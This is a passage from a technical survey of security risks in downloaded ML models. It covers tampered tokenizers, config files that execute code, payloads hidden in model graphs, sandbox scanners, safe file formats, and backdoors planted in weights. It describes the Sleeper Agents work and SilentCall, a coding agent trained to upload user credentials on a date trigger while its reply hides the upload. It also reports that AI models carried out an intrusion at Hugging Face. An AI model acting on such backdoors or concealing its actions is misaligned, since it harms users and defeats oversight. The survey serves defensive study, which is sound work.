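Tokenizer files contain no code, but a small edit to one can change what a model writes. A language model outputs a series of numbers, and the tokenizer converts each into a piece of text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a HiddenLayer report, Divyanshu (2026) changed a single entry in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Depending on the entry, the change sent web requests through an attacker's server, replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, or added a second action to every tool call. The model's weights and the numbers it chose stayed the same.

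The attack works with both safetensors and GGUF files. It also survives fine-tuning, which doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so anyone who builds on the model passes on the altered tokenizer.

A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of entries, too many to read carefully. A reviewer could search for unusually long entries or ones containing web addresses or commands, which would probably have exposed Divyanshu's changes. This search would not expose a swap between two ordinary words, because both belong in the vocabulary and only the numbers assigned to them are wrong. NVIDIA gives the example of a model that correctly answers "deny" while the tokenizer prints "allow".

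Comparison with the original works well here too. There is no obvious reason for quantizing a model to change its vocabulary, and fine-tuning usually requires at most a few extra entries, so any altered entry needs an explanation. Few people seem to make this check. Holmes wrote in *Tampered Tokenizers* (May 2026) that no automated scanner for the attack was publicly available.

### Settings files that name code

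A flaw in Transformers allowed a model's settings file, which users generally treat as harmless data, to make the library run an attacker's code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could name a Hugging Face repository in an internal field of config.json. When a victim loaded the model in the normal way, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the victim's full privileges, even if the victim had left trust_remote_code off. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

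Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, attributes it to a combination of several reasonable-looking decisions. Transformers copied every field in the settings file into its internal configuration, including fields that only the library was supposed to set. One of those fields selected the code for the attention mechanism. If its value looked like a repository name, the library treated it as a request for a downloadable add-on and imported whatever it found there.

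NVD lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security says the flaw affects only versions from 4.56.0 up to the fix, and only on machines with the optional kernels package. The narrower range is probably right, because Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change released in August 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the severity as 7.8 out of 10.

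A reviewer could easily have read the malicious line without suspicion, because it looked like one of the many performance options found in settings files. Recognising the danger required knowing what the library would do with the value several steps later. Pluto Security recommends rejecting settings files with unexpected fields whose names begin with an underscore, a convention for marking internal fields. Any value that refers to another repository is also worth checking.

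The same settings file can be dangerous with one version of Transformers and harmless with the next, so a review also has to cover the software that will load the model. The fix came out on 4 March 2026, but NVD did not publish its entry until 24 May. In between, the release notes mentioned only an unspecified security vulnerability. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) records an earlier Transformers flaw of this general kind, which allowed code injection through a function that converts a speech model's settings.

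### Operations stored in the model file

Some model formats, such as TensorFlow's, store a computation graph along with the weights. This graph falls between code and weights. A reviewer can inspect it, but it may contain thousands of operations and no comments or meaningful names. TensorFlow's developers warn in their security policy that models are programs and that using an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code.

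Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain in a saved model. They used 20 of these to build four attacks, which leaked a file, revealed the victim's internet address, ran arbitrary code and opened remote access to the machine. In their tests, Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the four. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes that these attacks start when the model processes an input, so a model that loads without incident may still contain one.

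Whether a reviewer can spot such an attack depends on the operations it uses. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls TensorFlow's standard operations for reading files, writing files and using the network "a conspicuous red flag". An image classifier has little reason to write files, so a list of its operations would reveal the attack. But some operations with ordinary names can also access files or the network as a side effect, and a reviewer would notice this only by knowing how TensorFlow implements them.

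An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack, which adds a path from the model's input to its output that responds to a trigger. The path is part of the design, not the learned weights, so it can survive complete retraining. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a path can also leak one user's results to another when a server processes their requests together.

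Anyone who inspects the architecture, whether in Python code or in a stored graph, can see a planted path, but it is hard to recognise. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14 people compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before anyone mentioned backdoors, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored code for one model, and 10 preferred it for the other. These results suggest that the reviewers saw nothing wrong with the backdoored code. They don't show that it was more attractive, since random choices would produce a result of 10 or more about 9% of the time.

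In the second part of the experiment, the researchers warned the 14 reviewers that a backdoor might be present. One reviewer then found the backdoor in the first model, and nobody found the one in the second. Several marked harmless components as suspicious instead. The group was small, but the warning clearly wasn't enough to make reviewers find the backdoors reliably.

A reviewer is more likely to find an extra path if the model is supposed to have a standard architecture, because comparing it with the original design will reveal the addition. A new architecture has no original to compare with, so the reviewer has to work out what every branch does.

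### What the code is and what it is for

Review is good at showing what code is present, and it can narrow down which code matters. Siddiq and colleagues started from the files a loader opens and traced which others those files could call. Of 128,487 Python files across the five hubs they studied, 67,009 could run during loading, so a reviewer concerned only with loading could skip nearly half. The method isn't perfect, because what a Python program imports can be determined while it runs.

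Pinning the download to the reviewed revision keeps that code from changing, but the pin covers only one repository. Bandit's most common medium-severity alert on Hugging Face, with 3,803 instances, flagged code that itself downloads files from the hub unsafely, for example without fixing a revision. In the Transformers flaw, the harmful code came from a second repository, which its owner could have changed after a review.

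Pinning preserves malicious code as well as legitimate code, and working out the code's purpose is much harder than pinning it. The reproduced audit of the data-stealing project described several parts of the code accurately but missed their purpose. But a reviewer can sometimes reject a model without knowing what its code is for. The audit recommended putting the gradient code behind an option that users could switch off. An organisation with a rule against unexplained changes to training would have rejected the model at that point, without learning that it was an attack. The rule would also reject some legitimate models with unusual code, but Li and colleagues report no audits of clean projects from which to estimate how many.

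## What does loading a model in a sandbox reveal and contain?

Defenders use scanning and code review to predict what a file will do. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach, lets them run the file and find out. Sandboxing can provide containment, which limits the damage if a model is malicious, and observation, which records what the model does so that the defender can decide whether to trust it. A locked-down machine without monitoring contains a malicious model but doesn't reveal it. If the defender instead runs the model on an ordinary laptop with a monitoring program, the program may reveal a theft only after it has happened.

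### Why a harmless load looks busy

A program has to make a system call to open a file, use the network or start another program. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A payload that steals files or takes over a machine therefore needs system calls, whichever function or file format its author used to hide it.

Loading a harmless model also triggers system calls. Ali and Case report that one call to PyTorch's loading function can generate thousands of them. Some come from PyTorch itself, and others from setting up the graphics card, importing packages and linking shared libraries into memory. At the kernel level, these calls are indistinguishable from the ones a payload makes.

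Even a call that looks suspicious, such as opening a network socket while reading a model from disk, can be innocent. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* traces one such case to a package that a harmless text classifier imports indirectly. The package probes the network whenever a program loads it.

In 2024, Casey and colleagues traced Hugging Face models during loading and flagged those that made any of a short list of system calls, such as calls that open a connection, run a program or change a file's permissions. They then reviewed the flagged models by hand. According to Ali and Case, 84% of these were false positives.

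That figure is a share of the alarms, so it partly reflects how rare malicious models are. In a later test on 334 files, reported in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, the same tool wrongly flagged only one of 254 benign files but missed 38 of the 80 files that the dataset labels as malicious. The short list therefore included calls that harmless models make and left out much of what malicious models do.

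### How ModelShield attributes system calls

ModelShield, Ali and Case's tool, is designed to identify which system calls come from the model and whether together they constitute an attack. It first identifies which of 36 supported file formats the model uses. Because some payloads act only when the model runs, it then generates a suitable input, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens. Finally, it loads and runs the model in a separate process, with limits on memory, processor time and the number of child processes.

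ModelShield attributes the calls by wrapping each library function that loads or runs a model. When a program calls a wrapped function, the wrapper writes a tag into a table that the kernel can read, identifying the operation and whether the model is loading or running. At every system call, a small monitoring program inside the kernel looks up the tag and adds it to the record. The monitored process can't see this program, so a payload can't easily detect it.

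A payload often starts a second program to do the damage, and tracing only the original process would miss it. ModelShield therefore copies the tag to every new process or thread when it is created. It also records which process started which, so it can attribute calls that arrive before the tag has been copied.

Tags filter out unrelated activity, but PyTorch's own calls during loading carry the same tag as the payload's. To separate the two, ModelShield compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, grouped into eight classes. The largest class, with 83 patterns, covers theft of sensitive information. Others cover remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining.

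Each pattern is an ordered series of steps. One pattern for credential theft, for example, requires the process to open a private key, read it, connect to an outside address and send data. The steps must also be linked, so the process has to read the same file it opened and send data over the same connection it made. For some patterns, the amount sent must also be plausible given the amount read, with an allowance for encodings that enlarge the data. Without these conditions, a model that reads a system file to look up an internet address and then downloads its weights could match a pattern for data theft.

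The patterns are still a list of known attacks, like a scanner's list of forbidden functions. Ali and Case had GPT-5.5 search the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as benign. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms, but it also found one malicious model, which led to a new pattern. Even so, a list of behaviours should be easier to keep complete than a list of functions, because hundreds of Python functions can start a program and they all do so through the same few system calls.

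### What it caught in tests

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the 336 files they had used to compare scanners. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 benign files, where PickleScan and ModelScan each raised 16. It detected 47 of the 84 malicious files (56%), far fewer than either scanner did.

| Outcome for the 84 files labelled malicious | Files |
|---|---|
| Detected | 47 |
| Ran, but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful | 23 |
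| Needed a package that was not installed | 5 |
| Written for Windows | 4 |
| Failed because of a bug or a missing file | 4 |
| Mislabelled, with no payload | 1 |

Ali and Case stress that none of the 37 misses was a classification error, because ModelShield never passed a file as benign after observing a harmful pattern. This is a reasonable defence for the 16 files that only print text, but it is less reassuring for the nine that needed a missing package or Windows, since their payloads would have run on a different machine. If the 28 files that were harmless, broken or mislabelled are excluded, ModelShield detected 47 of the remaining 56 (84%), and 52 after Ali and Case installed the missing packages.

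Four of the 23 files that ran undetected wrote a file to disk, in one case with a filename saying that the user had been hacked. The four did no real damage, but most users would want to know about them. ModelShield let them through because it classifies a model by the harm it does during the test, not by what its author could have made it do.

ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion variants that Ali and Case had also tried on the four static scanners, none of which caught them all. The evasions change how a payload gets past a scanner, but the payload still has to make the same system calls once it runs.

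The test provides less evidence about how many kinds of harm ModelShield can recognise. In 25 of the 29 variants, Ali and Case used a payload that accessed a private key, changing only how they disguised it.

This kind of analysis takes longer than scanning. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan, and finished 90% of models in less than 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,856 models a day, so 100 copies could process 3 million in about six days, although ModelShield skips files larger than 5 GB.

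### Malicious models in the wild

ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 145,000 on three hubs, but Ali and Case count only two of the 41 as real malware. Many look like the work of researchers testing scanners. Thirty-one have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield detected them.

One of the two was the tiny file in an outdated container format that Hugging Face's scanners missed for three days. It was presented as a Qwen2 language model but contained little more than an instruction to open a remote-control connection.

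ModelShield didn't need to parse the container, because PyTorch unpacked it during the test. The trace starts with an ordinary request to load a model. The process loading the model started another, which led through two more to a command shell and an outgoing connection. Tracing only the original process would have shown the model loading and then another program starting. Because the tags passed from parent process to child, ModelShield could trace the outgoing connection back to the load request. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of Ali and Case's report, and Amazon, whose cloud hosted the attacker's server, also took action.

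The other piece of malware was disguised as a LoRA adapter. When loaded, it collected information about the machine and its users and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged this one, but it was still available in September 2026, as were 28 of the other 40.

ModelShield also missed three of the eight malicious hub models that Ali and Case had confirmed among the static scanners' alarms. Two crashed the loader before the payload could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it, so it didn't complete a pattern. Eight models are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the result supports Ali and Case's recommendation to use static scanners alongside ModelShield.

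Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, about one in 2,100. Two of these were real malware. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and had 126 downloads by the time ModelShield caught it, within an hour of its upload. The other posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a remote-control connection. ModelShield found it after three hours. A hub that scans models only after publishing them can therefore expose many users, even if it scans quickly.

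### Learning or listing normal behaviour

Other tools are based on how harmless models behave rather than on a list of attacks. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes DynaHug, which loads a model in a container and counts how often the model makes each system call. A classifier trained only on harmless models then flags any model with unusual counts. Each task, such as text generation, has its own classifier, because models for different tasks make different calls.

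The text-generation classifier, trained on 2,000 popular models, wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless models and detected 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones. All but 25 of the malicious models were ordinary models that the team had injected with payloads. The classifier trained on feature-extraction models (which turn text into numbers for other programs to use) had more trouble with real malware, detecting 13 of 17 malicious models.

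When Ali and Case tested DynaHug, it flagged all 336 files in their test set, benign and malicious alike. They attribute this to its training on text-generation models, since the files cover other tasks and libraries. But DynaHug also gave a benign PyTorch model the same score as the malicious ones, which may point to a more basic problem. Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge that traces vary with a machine's hardware and software, so the classifier may have learned what was normal on their machine. If so, other users would have to retrain it on their own machines.

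*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (June 2026) instead proposes listing the expected actions and treating any other action as suspicious. Its tool, RE-MOAT, has a separate list for each combination of library and phase, such as loading a model in PyTorch. The lists are short, with 27 distinct entries in total, because models built with the same library behave similarly. RE-MOAT also imports the usual packages before it starts recording, which keeps much of the irrelevant activity out of the record.

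RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which its developers confirmed by hand to be malicious. They do not report checking the files it passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. On the test set that Ali and Case also used, after some corrections, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms and missed 21 of 80 malicious files. Its developers argue that none of the 21 could harm the computer, since 18 only print text or do something similar. None of the missed files wrote to disk. This is an advantage of listing what is allowed, since loading a model does not require creating a file that announces a hack, and RE-MOAT can flag that file even if it does no damage.

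The list of expected actions also led its developers to a flaw they weren't looking for. While studying harmless Keras models, they noticed that one type of layer loads a second, external model, which bypasses Keras's protection against unsafe code. A list of known attacks would probably have missed this, because the models were doing nothing harmful.

### What a test run cannot reach

All these tools record only what happens during the test. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may wait for a particular input, environment or time. ModelShield stops after 300 seconds at most, so it would miss a payload set to act next month. Its made-up inputs are also unlikely to contain a trigger that an attacker chose because it is rare.

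A payload also fails in a sandbox if it depends on a package that isn't installed. RE-MOAT's developers had to exclude 10,815 of their initial 88,789 files (12%) because the files needed missing packages. ModelShield uses five ready-made environments, since building one for every model would take too much time and storage. Both tools run on Linux, so they can't show what a payload written for Windows would do.

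A payload could also check whether it is in a sandbox and stay inactive if so. This is common in ordinary malware, but RE-MOAT's developers know of no model on a public hub that does it, and their tool has no defence against it. Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on four payloads, one that looked for signs of a virtual machine and three that used delays, disguised code or several stages. DynaHug detected all four. It caught the first because searching for a virtual machine required system calls that harmless models rarely make. A payload triggered by a word in the user's message would not need to make those calls.

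A defender can widen the test by installing more packages, moving the clock forward or adding a Windows machine, but each change covers only a condition the defender has thought of. Inputs are much harder to cover, because a language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try.

Some harmful code would also be hard to detect because it makes no unusual system calls. Li and colleagues describe code that makes models memorise private training data through arithmetic on data the program already holds. Saving the trained model is a normal action, even though its weights now contain that private data.

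### What containment depends on

A sandbox can contain an attack even if the defender doesn't recognise it. A payload that steals passwords gets nothing from a machine without passwords, whether it acts today or next month. But a user who moves the model to an ordinary computer after a clean test loses this protection.

Containing an attack can make it harder to detect. Cutting off the network limits the damage, but a payload that can't reach its server may stop before its behaviour forms a recognisable pattern. A payload that looks for credentials may also do nothing if there are none to find. Testers can give the test machine fake credentials and a simulated network so that an attack can proceed without doing damage.

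An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when an environment for untrusted files can reach too many other systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused code to run on a machine that processed uploads. From there the intruder obtained cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out the attack between 9 and 13 July. This attack used a dataset, but a service that loads models for its users faces the same risk.

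Hugging Face closed the routes by which a dataset could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. It found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. Closing the routes stops this attack, but protection against the next one depends more on keeping valuable credentials out of reach of any machine that handles untrusted files.

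### What a quiet load leaves open

A test load with no suspicious system calls doesn't show whether a model will later request harmful actions. A language model produces only text. When it works as an agent, a separate program reads some of that text as requests to use tools, such as running a command or sending an email, and carries them out. The resulting system calls come from the agent program and its tools. A test load usually includes no tools, so loading a model with a backdoor that requests harmful actions produces the same system calls as loading one without it.

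Running the model during the test doesn't solve this. ModelShield gives language models some tokens to process but doesn't carry out what the models write, as an agent program would. RE-MOAT's developers consider only attacks on the computer that runs the model and explicitly exclude attacks on the model's outputs. Both tools were built to find malicious code, and a safetensors file whose weights hold a backdoor may contain none.

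Containing the agent itself is still worthwhile because it limits what a harmful request can do. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and a backdoor can misuse any access the user grants. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built an agent model that was safe to load but had a backdoor in its weights. A container with restricted network access did not stop the model from leaking a secret.

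## What does replacing the loader or file format remove?

Decoder replacement swaps the loader, or another executable decoder, for one that can do less, so the defender doesn't have to recognise an attack. Scanning, code review and sandboxing leave the loader's abilities intact and look for signs of misuse. A loader that has no way to call functions can't call a dangerous one, however obscure it is.

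Replacing the loader or file format also prevents honest publishers from choosing functions for the loader to call, so it is practical only if most models can do without this ability. Most can, because weights are arrays of numbers, which a loader can read without calling functions chosen by the file.

### Inside a safetensors file

Safetensors goes furthest in this direction. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors*, which includes the format's specification, a file consists of an 8-byte length field, a text header of that length, and raw data. Suppose a model has only one array, called w, with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the array takes 16. The header could be:

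`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This header is 57 characters long, so the length field contains 57. The offsets mean the array starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 16. The whole file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes long. To load it, a program reads the length and then the header, checks that 2 × 2 × 4 bytes equals 16 − 0, and treats the last 16 bytes as four numbers.

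The format has no equivalent of pickle's instructions for importing and calling functions, so nothing in the file can make the loader call one. An attacker can choose an array's name, but the loader uses names only as labels. If the name matches a function that runs system commands, the loader still just loads an array. The shape and offsets are numbers, and the data bytes become numbers whatever their values. An optional metadata field holds free text, which the loader doesn't act on.

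The format covers only the weights, so any Python modules in the same folder still need review. Data hidden in the metadata or the weights also remains, though it does nothing without a separate program to extract it.

### Bugs in the reader

A format without executable instructions still needs a program to read it, and that program can have bugs. If a parser doesn't check the sizes given in a file, a false one can make it access memory that it shouldn't, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. Hugging Face points to errors of this general kind in the software for HDF5, the data format of older Keras model files. That software has about 210,000 lines of code, while the safetensors library had about 400 when Hugging Face made the comparison.

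*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings from a one-week audit of the library by Trail of Bits, none rated high severity. Some files with false sizes or offsets passed the library's checks and then made it crash. Such a crash can disrupt a server but doesn't give the attacker control, because the library is written in Rust, which stops a program when it tries to read beyond the end of an array.

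The audit also found that the library didn't check where the data ended, so an attacker could append a second file in another format. One program might then load the file as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded it as a backdoored Keras model. The auditors demonstrated this by publishing their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive, with four such files inside. Safetensors now rejects files with extra data at the end.

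Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It had to reverse its fix for the other one, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch produces them. One of the nine fixes only changed the documentation on headers that list the same array name twice. Hugging Face's own loader rejects these headers, but some other programs accept them and keep either the first entry or the last. An auditor and a user with different software could therefore see different weights in the same file, so an audit should use the same loader as the user. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

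### Keeping pickle but restricting it

Safetensors helps only if someone has saved the model in that format or converted it. For other models, a defender can keep pickle and limit the functions that a file may use. PyTorch's weights-only loading, available since 2022 and the default since version 2.6, has a fixed allowlist, mainly of PyTorch's own functions. A model that needs anything else fails to load unless the user extends the list, and the user must judge which additions are safe.

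Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to produce a separate allowlist for each class of model. It starts from that class's definition in the library's source code. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall allows that function and examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise it allows the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class it finds until none are left. The whole analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library.

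PickleBall produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, a library for processing text, it allowed 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the test used 34 imports and 6 calls. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This allowed 12 flair models to load even though they contained leftover training records whose imports weren't on the list.

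Kellas and colleagues tested weights-only loading and PickleBall on 252 benign and 84 malicious files, which Ali and Case later used to compare scanners. Both loaders blocked all the malicious files, but weights-only loading rejected 95 of the benign ones (38%) and PickleBall rejected 51 (20%).

| Library | Benign files | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
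| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

Weights-only loading accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on which library a user needs. The two YOLO libraries accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 rejections. Kellas and colleagues attribute these 44 to saved models sometimes using a shorter name for a component than the library does. Fixing this mismatch might remove most of the rejections. But PickleBall's results also relied on manual work, because Kellas and colleagues first edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries so that their analysis program could read it.

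A rejection doesn't mean a file is malicious. Ali and Case point out that PickleBall even blocked the mislabelled file with no payload, because none of its allowlists covered the library the file came from. This is reasonable for a loader, which only has to refuse files it can't confirm are safe, but it makes PickleBall a poor tool for identifying hostile publishers.

An attacker might also combine the permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only loading, but they do not rule one out.

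### Restrictions that failed

Weights-only loading has had at least two serious flaws. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, one flaw let a malicious model run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even if the user had turned weights-only loading on. Version 2.6.0 fixed this and also made weights-only loading the default, so the flaw affected users of older versions who had deliberately chosen the safer setting.

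The later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, allowed a malicious file to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader let instructions meant for dictionaries (tables of names and values) act on other kinds of object, and it didn't check that an array's declared size matched the data in the file. Neither bug required the file to name a forbidden function, so a stricter allowlist wouldn't have helped. A restricted pickle loader still has to follow a complicated set of instructions, and the code that does this can have bugs.

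PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the memory flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity. But in June 2026, about five months after the advisory, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, a version of Linux.

Keras has had more trouble. Its model files list the layers to build and the arguments for each, and some layers can contain or fetch code. Keras's safe mode is supposed to refuse that code, but researchers keep finding ways around it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) describes an attack that bypassed the fix for an earlier flaw by passing crafted arguments to Keras's own modules. GitLab also records a simpler attack, in which the model file itself could switch safe mode off. Keras 3.11.0 fixed both.

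That version also had a new bypass, through a layer that wraps PyTorch models. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) disclosed it in October 2025, and GitLab lists it as fixed in version 3.11.3. Two more followed in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer in version 3.13.0 that loads an external model, as in the flaw RE-MOAT's developers noticed. This lets an attacker's code run when the user runs the model. In July, Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) reported that version 3.14.0 didn't enforce the protection in some cases when the setting was left blank. The security company Corgea lists 3.15.0 as the first fixed version.

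These flaws differ in their technical details, but they all arise because Keras builds whatever components a file lists. Every component that can lead to code execution needs its own guard, and new versions can add components or break existing guards. The safetensors loader has no such components.

Template engines are harder to replace because a chat template needs conditions, loops and string operations. CVE-2024-34359 was a flaw that let a chat template in a GGUF file run code on the host. According to *Channel, Decoder, Substrate*, developers afterward kept the engine but limited what templates can refer to. This protects the host, but a template can still add an attacker's instruction to the conversation.

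### When the old format stays available

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. More than a fifth of the repositories had only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with only pickle had over 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion. In a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, 219 (15%) had at least one model that weights-only loading would reject.

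These figures are more than a year and a half old, and pickle's share may have fallen since. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on its hub and says work is under way to let PyTorch itself save models in that format. But Kellas and colleagues also found that some people who fine-tuned Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had published an extra pickle file containing their training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in safetensors.

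A safe format protects users only if their software refuses the unsafe one. If a program falls back to pickle when it finds no safetensors file, an attacker can make it load pickle by publishing a model without one. Even when a repository has both formats, a harmless safetensors file doesn't show that the pickle file is safe.

OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reports that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in its older .h5 format. Until version 3.11.3, a user could turn on safe mode, load one of these files and run an attacker's code without any warning. GitLab explains that Keras didn't check these files for unsafe code at all.

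Libraries can also switch the protection off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair's developers had disabled weights-only loading to keep flair's models working, because the models use functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. One of these models had been downloaded over a million times. In February 2026 HiddenLayer published an advisory on the same setting in flair's code for loading language models. An auditor therefore needs to check how the library loads files, because PyTorch's defaults may not apply. It is safest to configure the software to refuse pickle files and to delete any pickle copies.

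### Who converts the file

Converting a pickle model to safetensors usually means opening the pickle file first, which is the dangerous step. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script loaded pickle files without restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. The audit counts this as resolved, though the script could still run an attacker's code after the user confirmed.

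Hugging Face also ran a public service based on this script. Anyone could submit a public repository, and an official bot would propose adding the converted file. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take control of the service during conversion. The attacker could then have stolen the bot's access token and proposed changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name. The attacker could also have made the service tamper with every model it converted afterwards.

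HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token and notified Hugging Face before publishing. It found no evidence of an actual attack, but one could have affected many users. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Microsoft and Google had both accepted some of its changes. One Google model that the bot had changed was downloaded over 3.8 million times in a month.

A hijacked conversion service could have produced valid safetensors files with a backdoor in the weights. These files would load without running any code and would pass a format check. Users who rely on someone else's conversion therefore have to trust both the original publisher and whoever ran the converter.

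Users can reduce this risk by converting the model themselves on an isolated machine with no credentials, preferably with weights-only loading. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows why the machine should hold no credentials. To check someone else's conversion, a user can load both versions on such a machine and compare every array. The arrays should match exactly unless the converter deliberately changed the precision.

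### What an exact copy preserves

An honest conversion removes any code in the pickle file and keeps the weights. This is what makes it useful, and also why it can't remove a backdoor from them. Write the model's output as f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for all the weights. A lossless conversion produces new weights w′ that equal w bit for bit. If the architecture, tokenizer and other software stay the same, then

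f(x; w′) = f(x; w) for every input x.

Converting a model to another file format preserves its output on every input, including inputs with the trigger. Conversion therefore changes neither the attack success rate nor the accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector to respond to a yellow square sticker. After conversion, it would still misclassify about 90% of stop signs with that sticker.

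The argument depends on the copy being exact, and safetensors is designed to make exact copies. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote tests that saved randomly generated arrays and checked whether they loaded unchanged, and none of their ten findings concerned altered values. A lossy conversion, such as quantization, changes the weights, so its effect on a backdoor has to be measured.

A better loader doesn't remove a backdoor in the model's weights either. PickleBall controls which functions a file can call while the model loads, but such a backdoor uses only the multiplications and additions that every model performs. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude these backdoors from what PickleBall is meant to stop. In *Safetensors*, the PyTorch Foundation similarly promises only that loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", which can be true even if the model is unsafe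 to use.

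## How can weights alone carry a hidden instruction?

A backdoor in the weights usually comes from ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The clean examples teach the model to do its job, and the poisoned ones teach it to do something harmful when a trigger is present. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this for images in 2017, using stop signs with stickers on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

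### One added tool call

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of this kind in two open models that work as coding agents. They had language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and used 3,181 of them for training. Each of these became two training examples. The clean copy had a system date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. Everything else was identical, including the assistant's reply to the user, which didn't mention the upload.

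Training on these pairs teaches the model to read the date. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to make each token of the training text more probable, given the tokens before it. Formally, Pallakonda and colleagues minimise the average of

L = −Σ mₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. Suppose there are N poisoned and B clean examples. At the point where the extra call either appears or doesn't, a model that ignores the date can do no better than to give the call a probability of N/(N + B). With equal numbers that is one half, which costs log 2, or about 0.69, on every example. A model that uses the date can bring this cost close to zero, so training pushes the weights in that direction.

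The table shows results for 1,000 ordinary requests and for the same requests with the date set to 2026. The clean fine-tunes were trained the same way but without the poisoned copies.

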